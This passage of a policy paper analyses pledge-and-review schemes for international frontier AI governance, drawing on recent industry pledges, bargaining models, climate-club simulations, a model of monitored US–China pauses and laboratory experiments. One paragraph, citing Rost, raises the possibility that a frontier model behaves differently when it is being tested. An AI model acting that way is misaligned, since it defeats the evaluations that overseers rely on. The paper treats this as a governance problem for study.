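The Hiroshima framework comes closer than the others to the reporting half of pledge and review, because every participant answers the same questions. It grew out of G7 talks during Japan's presidency in 2023. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with eleven commitments in areas such as risk management, security, data protection and transparency. Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign the code in the way they signed the White House's list. In February 2025, the OECD opened a voluntary reporting scheme that gave organisations a way to show support for the code.

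Each participating organisation fills in a questionnaire with seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The sections cover how the organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it tells the public about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does for wider human interests. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, and their reports appeared in April 2025. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and some much smaller organisations that build nothing near the frontier.

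The OECD does not audit the answers. Many of the questions are open-ended, which makes comparison harder than the common format suggests. If one developer describes its testing in two paragraphs and another in two pages, the second may have tested more thoroughly or just written more. A reader would want to know how many people tested the model, for how long, what they found and whether the company delayed a release as a result. Governments adapting the questionnaire for national reports could ask for those details directly.

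### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the launch of the Call for Control, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and making sure the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

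The outside auditor adds to the 2023 commitments, which relied on companies to check themselves. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* calls it the most interesting feature and compares it to banks' and public companies' use of independent auditors. But the signatories did not name any auditors or set standards for what they must test, and no federal agency supervises the arrangement. Under the four layers, the auditors report to the board, so a company could receive a damning report, correct half of the problems and never tell the public about any of them. The Hiroshima framework produces public reports, but nobody audits them.

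The White House has at least set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met the companies on 3 December and announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. If a company announces that it has hired an auditor, outsiders will be able to see that it has done so, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.

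Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it might also gain some legal force. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that public pledges could let the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, act against a company that broke them. Duball points out, however, that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA.

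Participation was narrower than in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. In November, Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, but Google and Meta did not. Six governments and ten companies backed that declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and the companies accepted some independent testing. With several pledges on offer, a company can choose the one that suits it and still say it has made a commitment. Governments could do the same if rival forums each had their own version of pledge and review.

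### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest company pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the vaguest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited about 60 people, including senior figures from AI companies, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, then held confidential talks to draft the principles. It published them on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had taken part, along with officials and academics.

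Most of the principles are broad. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten, among them that AI must serve human beings and the environment and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Firmer passages beneath them state that people should make decisions to kill, convict or refuse medical care, and that developers should test their systems rigorously before deployment. The drafters also wanted international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, matters companies cannot settle by themselves.

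Reports differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, also finds no list of signatories. Royal sources said the companies had shown their support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. Either way, the companies took on no duty to report and accepted no reviewer. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim was never to prescribe a regulatory system.

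A text like this could still help a journalist who wants to hold a company to its word, though it would be more useful with names on it. Stuart Russell welcomed these commitments, as he had welcomed the existence of any commitments at all in New Delhi, but he told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

### What self-reporting can and cannot do

Critics of these schemes object that a company reporting on itself will show what it wants people to see. The White House commitments partly support this objection, because the scores companies received depended entirely on what they had published. More disclosure would solve part of the problem, since a rule requiring publication is enough when a company has a test report and keeps it secret.

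In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that this remedy weakens as AI becomes more capable. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from the simple statistical tools that some American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. A court could evaluate a sentencing tool if its maker disclosed how it worked. But if a frontier model behaves differently during tests, an honest company could publish all its results and still give a false picture. Rost rated the six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The voluntary commitments also had the weakest institutional design of the six, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of powerful AI from the effect of weak rules. But the concern about test results also applies to audits and government inspections, and it would remain if reporting became compulsory.

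Defenders of publication can reply that the critics' best evidence exists because companies published something. Researchers were able to rank sixteen companies, find those that had said nothing about protecting their model weights, and identify claims that did not match the promise. Such rankings can have some effect. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that scores technology and telecoms companies on how they respect users' rights. The researcher interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy and usable information. That finding does not show whether the companies then treated their users better.

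Publication also gave lawmakers something to copy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea of promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability, argued that voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation. Zhang and colleagues credit the companies' frameworks with informing rules in the European Union, California and New York, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The signatories of the Joint Commitment wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps", in a passage quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

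The reply is more convincing about lawmaking than about compliance. Legislators can learn from a framework that a company has followed only partly, because the text shows what the company considers feasible. But they may also require no more than the industry already does. And companies will still find it easiest to withdraw the most burdensome promises, as Anthropic did, before any legislature has made them compulsory. A government that wants more than a prototype would need to combine the published framework with an audit and publish at least a summary of the findings.

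### From companies to countries

The company record is a poor guide to how many countries would keep their pledges. Companies make promises to governments that could regulate them if they misbehave, so a company that keeps its word may partly be trying to avoid a stricter law. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it said it would remind the companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". The United States and China have no government above them, no customers who can switch to a competitor, and no consumer protection agency that can take them to court over a misleading report. The 60% compliance rate at Seoul may therefore be too optimistic an estimate for countries.

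A government could do more than a company in other ways. OpenAI can promise to test only its own models. If China pledged that every frontier developer on its territory would publish a safety framework, and passed a law requiring it, the three companies that missed the Seoul deadline would have to comply, as would DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. A government can also demand internal documents that a company would not volunteer, so its reports could contain more than the companies' own if it were willing to ask for the information and let foreigners see it.

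The record is also too short to test the hope that pledges grow stronger over time. Companies have moved from one scheme to another, and none of the five schemes included an official assessment of whether companies had kept their promises under the previous one. The number of signatories fell from 20 in Seoul to six for the Joint Commitment. Regular reviews might have produced better results, or they might have driven some companies away.

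Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause does carry over to countries, which may have even more to lose from stopping alone.

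## A bargaining model of participation and ambition

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied the fear of acting alone mostly through models of environmental treaties. Because no authority can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, economists look for a stable group of members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual definition, under which a group is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In the standard models, only two or three countries can form a stable group, because the temptation to free-ride grows with the group's size.

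That result is hard to reconcile with the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Bård Harstad (2020) attributes the difference to how countries set their commitments. His explanation makes pledge and review look promising where many countries matter, but much less so for frontier AI.

### Smaller pledges and more members

In Harstad's model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then settle how much each will contribute, while outsiders do whatever suits them. In Kyoto-style bargaining, countries make conditional offers to cut their emissions further if the others do too. Harstad represents the outcome as a deal in which every member gives the other members' interests the same weight as its own. Under pledge and review, each country writes its pledge alone and gives the others' interests less weight. The weight on others' interests,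 w, is 1 for the negotiated deal and would be 0 for a country that ignored everyone else.

If membership is fixed, a lower w leads members to cut emissions less and invest less in clean energy, and leaves them all worse off, as critics of the Paris approach had warned. But if countries are free to stay out, a lower w also makes joining less demanding, so more of them join. The additional members can more than make up for the lower ambition.

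Harstad (2022), in *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, shows why a country that writes its own pledge may still give the others some weight. In that model all the parties must approve the full set of pledges, and a party could respond to a stingy pledge by holding out for a better one. No country knows how much delay the others will tolerate, so each pledges somewhat more than it would like. Under conditions Harstad considers reasonable, the weight w that a country gives the others is above zero but below one half.

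Pledge and review for AI, as defined here, has no such vote, so other governments could criticise a pledge but not block it. Unless criticism proved as effective as a veto, w would probably be lower than in Harstad's account.

Harstad also works out when the members would prefer pledge and review to a negotiated deal. They prefer it if there are many potential members, or if few countries would join regardless of the terms. (European Union members, for example, cannot easily opt out of an environmental agreement individually.) If most of the important countries would join anyway, easier terms sacrifice ambition and gain few members.

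To illustrate the condition, Harstad infers from the 195 countries in the Paris Agreement that its w was about 1/97. The countries certain to join would then have preferred Paris to a Kyoto-style deal only if there were 28 or fewer of them. Kyoto had 37 countries with binding targets. The calculation is weak evidence for the model because it infers w from the membership that the model is meant to explain. A simpler explanation is that countries joined Paris because they pledged what they were going to do anyway. Harstad accepts that this could account for the high participation, but argues that it does not explain why governments changed procedure between Kyoto and Paris.

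### A worked example

A one-period version illustrates the trade-off with small numbers, leaving out the investments and repeated rounds in Harstad's model. The units are arbitrary, but for AI a contribution could be the time a country's developers spend testing a model before release.

Each country's payoff is the sum of all countries' contributions minus half the square of its own. An outsider contributes 1, the amount that maximizes its own payoff. In an agreement with m members, each member also counts a share w of the benefit to each of the other m − 1 members, so it contributes 1 + w(m − 1). The extra amount, x = w(m − 1), is its ambition.

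A member that leaves saves the net cost of its extra effort, which is x²/2. But the remaining members now have one country fewer to consider, so each of the m − 1 reduces its contribution by w. The country that left therefore loses w(m − 1), which is also x. Staying is worthwhile as long as x²/2 is no more than x, or in other words as long as x is no more than 2. The largest stable membership is therefore

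m = 1 + 2/w,

rounded down to a whole number. Harstad's full model gives the same formula.

Suppose there are 50 countries. With w = 1, three join and each adds 2, for a total of 6. Under pledge and review, with w = 0.1, 21 join. Each gives its partners a tenth as much weight but has ten times as many of them, so it also adds 2. The total is 42, seven times as much.

The equal contributions of 2 depend on the shape of the cost curve. Harstad shows that if costs rise faster than the square of the contribution, each member of the larger group adds less than a member of the smaller one would. The costs of delaying an AI model might well rise this way, since a week's delay may do a developer little harm, while six months could lose it the lead.

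Now suppose that only five countries matter. With w = 1, three of them still join and add a total of 6. With w = 0.1, the formula would allow 21 members, so all five join. Each adds 0.4, for a total of 2. Full participation therefore achieves a third of what three countries achieve with w = 1.

Frontier AI is closer to the five-country case, and even five may be too many, because so much of the work takes place in the United States and China.

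Setting w at 0.5 would work better than either of these, because all five countries would join and add 2 each, for a total of 10. If reviews and public criticism could raise w from 0.1 to 0.5, the total would increase fivefold without losing any participants. Harstad's model takes w as an input, so it does not show whether reviews can raise it.

Governments may also choose pledge and review when it is the worse option for the world. With six relevant countries, w = 0.1 brings in all six, but they add only 3 in total, compared with 6 from three countries at w = 1. Each of the three that would have joined the demanding deal still gains more from the easy one, about 2.4 instead of 2, because it does less and shares the effort with five other countries instead of two. Harstad finds the same tendency in the full model, where the committed countries switch to pledge and review too soon.

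### Adding a benefit for members only

A market-access incentive changes the calculation. Suppose every member receives a benefit B, such as easier access to chips, and loses it on leaving. Staying is now worthwhile as long as x²/2 is no more than x + B. The largest stable membership becomes

m = 1 + (1 + √(1 + 2B))/w.

With five countries, w = 1 and B = 4, all five join and each adds 4, for a total of 20. Without the benefit, only three join, and they add 6 in total. The same benefit has no effect when pledges have w = 0.1, because all five would have joined anyway and they still add only 2 in total.

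Harstad concludes that linking trade to a climate agreement may bring in more countries, but that its ultimate value is in letting members adopt a more demanding procedure without losing too many participants. An AI agreement that gave chips or market access to any country with a published pledge, however modest, would lose most of that value. It would do better to offer these benefits in return for a demanding commitment that some of the important countries would otherwise refuse.

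The problem is that the required benefit grows much faster than the ambition it supports. In the example, five members adding 4 each require a benefit of 4, while nine members at w = 1 would add 8 each and require a benefit of 24.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found a similar limit in a simulation based on real trade and emissions data. In the model, each of 15 world regions decides whether to join a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

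| Carbon price per ton | Without a tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | No region joins | All join at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $50 | No region joins | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | No region joins | Even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, and most tariffs achieve very little |

The American decision shows why small tariffs can be effective. Suppose the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, where it would benefit from the others' cuts and make few of its own. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Part of that comes from avoiding the tariff, but more comes from charging it to countries still outside. That second gain would disappear if every country joined.

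Membership costs much more with a target carbon price of $100 a ton than with one of $50, but the tariff on outsiders stays the same. Many regions therefore choose to stay out and pay the tariff, and with fewer members, the tariff applies to less of the outsiders' trade. At middling tariff rates, the average global carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

Nordhaus concludes that an agreement will not achieve much unless it penalizes countries for staying out. Harstad would agree that voluntary pledges get less from each country when membership is fixed, but thinks they can attract many members without a penalty. The two models differ mainly in what joining requires. Every member of Nordhaus's club must meet the same carbon price, so a country cannot choose easier terms for itself when it joins.

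An incentive that works for a modest AI standard can fail completely for a demanding one. Faster export approvals might persuade a government to require its developers to publish safety frameworks, but would be unlikely to persuade it to hold back the country's best model for a year.

### When restraint helps a rival

So far the example has treated restraint as costly but not as a gift to competitors. Suppose each extra unit also costs a country r in lost competitive position. Leaving now saves rx as well as x²/2, and members stay only if x is no more than 2(1 − r). The largest stable membership becomes

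m = 1 + 2(1 − r)/w.

When r reaches 1, no country joins at any value of w, because the lost position cancels the whole benefit a country gets from its own extra restraint. The table gives the results for five relevant countries.

| Assumption | Negotiated deal, w = 1 | Self-chosen pledges, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit or competitive loss | 3 join and add 6 in total | 5 join and add 2 |
| Benefit of 4 for members | 5 join and add 20 | 5 join and add 2 |
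| Competitive loss of 0.5 | 2 join and add 2 | 5 join and add 2 |
| Competitive loss of 0.8 | Nobody joins | 5 join and add 2 |
| Competitive loss of 1 | Nobody joins | Nobody joins |

Competition therefore favours pledge and review over a demanding deal, but only because the demanding deal collapses first. A benefit could compensate for the loss, but with r = 1, the benefit needed to keep all five countries at w = 1 doubles from 4 to 8.

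The formula assumes that members keep making the same pledges despite the loss. If they reduced their pledges to account for the loss, three countries could still cooperate at r = 1 and w = 1, adding 1 each, but five countries with w = 0.1 would reduce their pledges to zero.

The model also assumes that a country loses the same amount by holding back whatever its rivals do. But if every country held back equally, none would fall behind. The danger would then be that a member secretly resumed work while the others waited.

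### Gan's model of a frontier AI pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries, with the United States and China in mind. During the pause, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but continue their safety research. Each prefers a joint pause to a race but would do better still by advancing in secret while the other waited, so without monitoring, both race.

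With monitoring, a country can catch the other cheating, restart its own programme and deny the other most of its advantage. Both countries have to pay for the monitoring in advance. Gan's condition for an agreement is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

In the main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1 and a successful secret advance 3.2. Each country will therefore accept a monitoring burden of up to 1.5. How much monitoring they need depends on how long a country has to respond to the other's secret advance. The follower starts six months behind but would take 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. At first, about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, which run out as it catches up.

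The follower's catch-up time, initially 12 months, shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster, even though the visible gap between the two has not changed. It would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring, and below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

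| Terms of the pause | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |

Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of these values, so the months should not be read as forecasts. The finding that growing stocks of chips shorten the time to respond depends much less on those choices. It suggests that a long agreement would need monitoring that improved over time or an earlier date for restarting.

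The minimum monitoring that satisfies Gan's condition gives a cheat only about a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Many governments would want better odds of detection before stopping their most advanced research. Even with enough monitoring, both countries might race simply because each expects the other to.

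Gan's pause is far more demanding than pledge and review because both countries accept the same obligation and let somebody check their compliance. Annual national reports would often be too slow to catch cheating. If a country began cheating a year into the pause, it could overtake its rival in less than nine months, possibly before its next report was due.

In the worked example, a large competitive loss rules out any agreement because members have no way to stop a rival from gaining ground. In Gan's model, two rivals can cooperate even though each is tempted to break away, because they can detect cheating and respond. For the most demanding AI commitments, some form of inspection may therefore have to come before market access, since a trade benefit can compensate a government for being slower but gives it no way to check whether its rival has slowed down too.

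### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The worked example treats all countries as identical. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* notes that in models of this kind it does not really matter which countries join, only how many. For frontier AI it plainly does matter which countries join, since the 21 members in the first example could include neither the United States nor China.

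Nordhaus's regions differ and joined at different rates. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in only 45%. Gan finds that inequality can also weaken an agreement between two countries. If the leader could expect 55% rather than half of the control after a race, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat.

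If the United States and China were the only countries that mattered, the worked example would favour a negotiated deal. With w = 1, each would add 1 and neither would want to leave as long as r was at most 0.5. With w = 0.1, each would add only 0.1. The deal could hold without the rest of the world, but the two rivals would need to keep their competitive losses small.

The models also assume that countries can see what others contribute. In Harstad's model, countries keep their promises because the others would otherwise stop cooperating. Small pledges are easier to sustain, since a country saves little by breaking one. When Harstad allows some violations to go unnoticed, only agreements with a lower w survive. Countries therefore make less ambitious pledges when information is poor, even if all of them are honest. This is a serious problem for AI, where reviewers may know little more than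 what developers have told their governments. Gan assumes that any finding of cheating is true and public, which current AI monitoring cannot guarantee.

Adding up the benefits makes sense for the climate and for some AI safety work, such as published research that any developer can use. It works badly for a danger that a single careless developer could cause, where the example overstates what broad membership can achieve and understates the value of persuading the last capable developer to join.

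If safety depended entirely on the least careful country, a member whose departure would ruin the agreement would have a strong reason to stay rather than free ride. But a country that expected even one capable rival to remain outside would have little reason to join. Nordhaus considers a related case, in which climate damage becomes unlimited beyond some threshold, and suggests that an agreement might then survive one country leaving but not several countries joining and leaving.

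Threats have to be credible as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a party that leaves then gives up more. Gan's results partly support this, since shared safety research makes the pause last longer. But danger can make the threat to respond to cheating less credible. When Gan assumes that a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart development and make things worse. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

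Excluding a country from trade raises a similar difficulty. Nordhaus's small tariffs are credible because they benefit the countries that impose them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, he notes, would instead probably raise Europe's own energy prices. Refusing to sell chips or AI services is more like those sanctions, because the seller loses business. The excluded country may also retaliate. Nordhaus rules this out by assuming that governments have amended trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. A club without the United States would have trouble making the threat at all, because most of the computing power would be outside the club.

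In the worked example, the benefit of 4 secures full participation only if all five countries believe they would lose it by leaving. If they expect the others to keep selling to them, B falls to zero, two leave, and the total drops from 20 to 6.

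## Laboratory tests of pledges, reviews and trade threats

Bargaining models assume that governments know their own interests and act on them. Economists have also tested similar rules in experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums. Review usually changed players' pledges more than their contributions. Players contributed more under rules that tied each person's contribution to everyone else's.

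### Grading other players' pledges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 German students into groups of five. Each player received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily and reached zero only if the group contributed all 100 chips.

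The black chips represent cheap ways of cutting emissions and the red chips expensive ones. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid catastrophe with those alone. Once the pool held 50 chips, another red chip cost its owner €1 and was worth about €0.45 to each player, mostly because it lowered the risk, so the group gained more than the chip cost but the contributor lost money. Each player would end up with €24 if everybody contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed, including a fixed sum that each had at the start.

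Before contributing, players proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages, seeing everyone's choices after each stage. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and everyone saw the average grades. The grading took place before the contributions, between the two stages or after both.

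In all four versions, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading before or after the contributions raised players' proposed targets by about 13 chips, and players pledged more when the target was higher. But grading before the contributions or between the two stages had no clear effect on what players gave. When grading came afterwards, contributions were 19% higher than without review, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. Each of these versions had only ten groups, though, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if review had no effect (P = .112). The game ended once players had seen these grades, so any benefit must have come from knowing they would be graded.

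Before anyone had contributed, the students gave better grades to players who pledged more. Afterwards, among players who had contributed the same amount, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more, because those players had fallen further short of their pledges. Low pledges predicted contributions better than high ones did. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes did not. One or two free riders were usually enough to ruin a group's result, partly because other players gave less in the second stage after seeing how little they gave.

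### A vote that makes pledges binding

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got better results from a procedure also called pledge-and-review. Their experiment in Auckland was a simplified test of Harstad's bargaining theory. In each of 20 rounds, two players had 12 units each and chose how many to contribute, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. Contributions took effect immediately in the ordinary game, but in the three pledge-and-review versions both players first saw the pledges and voted on them. The computer carried out the pledges if both players accepted. Otherwise, neither contributed and each received a fallback payment.

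Payoffs were about 10% higher in all three pledge-and-review versions than in the ordinary game. The version with the highest contributions had a fixed fallback payoff of 12, the same as if nobody had contributed. Players in that version contributed 5.5 units on average, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game, and their contributions did not decline over the 20 rounds, whereas contributions without a vote did.

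In the other two versions, the fallback was set randomly at 6 or 18. Harstad's theory implies that players will pledge most when they do not know how much their partner would lose from a breakdown. In the version where players learned the fallbacks only after pledging, the predicted pledge was all 12 units, but players pledged about half that. Lippert and Tremewan think this was most likely because some players with a high fallback accepted poor offers out of kindness, which gave their partners less reason to be generous.

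The researchers attribute the vote's success to people who are willing to contribute if others do. These players could safely make a generous pledge because they could withdraw it if the other player's pledge was stingy. Voting no was also an effective punishment. If one player pledged all 12 units and the other pledged six, the generous player could vote no, losing 1.5 units while the other lost 7.5.

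The two experiments gave different results largely because "review" meant different things. In the German experiment, review was a grade that players could ignore, and nobody had to keep a pledge. Players in Auckland could veto pledges, which became binding once both players had accepted them. The Auckland groups were also smaller. Pledge and review for AI would not include a veto, so the German experiment is the closer match. Governments could come nearer to the Auckland version by agreeing that no pledge would take effect until every government had approved the full set, but they would still need a way to make sure everyone complied.

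### Penalties for breaking a pledge

Fines might help where governments can ignore criticism. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested fines and peer evaluation, separately and together, on 371 people from a university subject pool in Singapore. Participants played in groups of three for 18 rounds, and in each round every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Producing more earned a player more money but also raised everyone's risk of a disaster, which wiped out a player's earnings for the round. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, but in theory players who cared only about their own earnings would produce 25.8.

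The first three rounds measured how much people produced without an agreement. In four of the six versions, players then pledged limits on their production, put the pledges to a majority vote and decided individually whether to join the agreement. In two of those four, members who exceeded their pledges paid a fine for each extra unit. In three of the six versions, players gave reputation points to the group member they favoured, at the other member's expense, and the player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

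| Version | Joined the agreement | Members' pledges below their earlier production | Kept their pledge | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| No pledges, reputation points | – | – | – | 23.2 |
| Pledges | 85% | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges, reputation points | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges, fines | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines, reputation points | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

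None of the five additions changed production. Most players joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but the average pledge allowed more production than the average player chose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that treaties with excellent compliance records similarly require little change in behavior.

Fines failed because players could avoid them by promising little or staying out. Reputation points failed because, although players gave fewer points to people who produced more, those who lost points did not cut their production afterwards. Evaluation may even have made pledges more cautious, but the drop from 33% to 16% could be due to chance given the number of comparisons the researchers made. The repeated rounds also address the possible objection that players in the German experiment had too little time to react to their grades.

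A penalty for breaking AI pledges would give governments a similar reason to promise only what they already planned to do.

### One commitment for everyone

In the experiments described so far, each player chose a separate pledge. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared this with two ways of making a joint commitment. Each group had four players, who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project. In one version, players chose their own commitments. In another, they had to agree unanimously on a package with a separate amount for each player. In the third, each player proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became everyone's commitment. The table shows investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

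| | Own commitment | Package of separate amounts | Same minimum for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Commitments not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |

A common minimum without enforcement produced slightly more investment than individual commitments or packages did with enforcement. A player who raises an individual commitment pays more and obliges nobody else to do more. But if the player who proposed the lowest common minimum raises that proposal, everyone else's commitment rises too. Packages could also have tied players' commitments together, but with enforcement only 43% of package negotiations reached agreement, because players disagreed about who should pay how much. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, packages did as well as the common minimum.

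Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2021), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested a common commitment in a more realistic setting. Model UN students at six German and Swiss universities spent a day representing ten delegations, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU. At each university, one committee set a non-binding global goal and then let each country choose its own contribution, as in the Paris Agreement. The other committee negotiated a minimum carbon price for every country that supported the resolution.

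The two kinds of committee had about equally ambitious goals, but the carbon-price committees agreed to cut emissions by about 50% by 2050, while the national commitments in the Paris-style committees added up to less than 20%. The carbon price was supported by 93% of delegations, compared with 80% for the Paris rules. Delegates playing Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered to support a carbon price if the others kept it low. The EU, Japan, Canada and Australia cut more under the Paris rules than under the carbon price, but China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States cut less.

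However, the organisers also told delegates in the carbon-price committees that countries which rejected the resolution would pay a carbon tax on their exports. The Paris-style committees faced no such threat, so the tax may explain part of the higher participation and perhaps part of the larger cuts.

For AI, a common minimum might be a set number of days of independent testing before any frontier model is released. This would be easier to negotiate than a separate obligation for each country. But under the laboratory rule, the least willing participant sets the minimum, so one government that wanted no testing could reduce it to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise the same problem for climate change and suggest starting with a smaller club of major economies.

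### Making trade depend on contributing

A club would probably need some way to attract outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) examined what happens when countries make trade conditional on contributing to a shared goal. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against a club's tariffs, but this study allowed them to.

Students in groups of five each chose whether to contribute by handing in a red or black card. In the unlinked game, they received the full gains from trade whatever they did, so each earned more by not contributing. In the linked game, tariffs blocked trade between contributors and non-contributors, but trade within each camp was free. After five rounds of the unlinked game, the groups voted four times, each time choosing which game to play for the next five rounds.

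Linking trade to contributions turned the problem into one of coordination, in which each player's best choice depended on what the others did. When the gains from trade were high, a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four also contributed. Universal contribution and universal refusal were therefore both stable. Each player earned 22 tokens if everyone contributed and 17 if nobody did. If three contributed and two refused, the average fell to 12.8, because the group lost much of its trade without getting the full benefit of cooperation.

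The researchers varied the gains from trade and the voting rule. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to link the issues, and everyone could then choose freely. Under the other, linking required three votes out of five when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low, and if it passed, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute.

| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last phase | Average payoff in last phase, linked and unlinked |
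|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 and 17.9 |
| High | 3, binding on those in favour | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 and 18.8 |
| Low | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 and 9.9 |
| Low | 4, binding on those in favour | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 and 10.2 |

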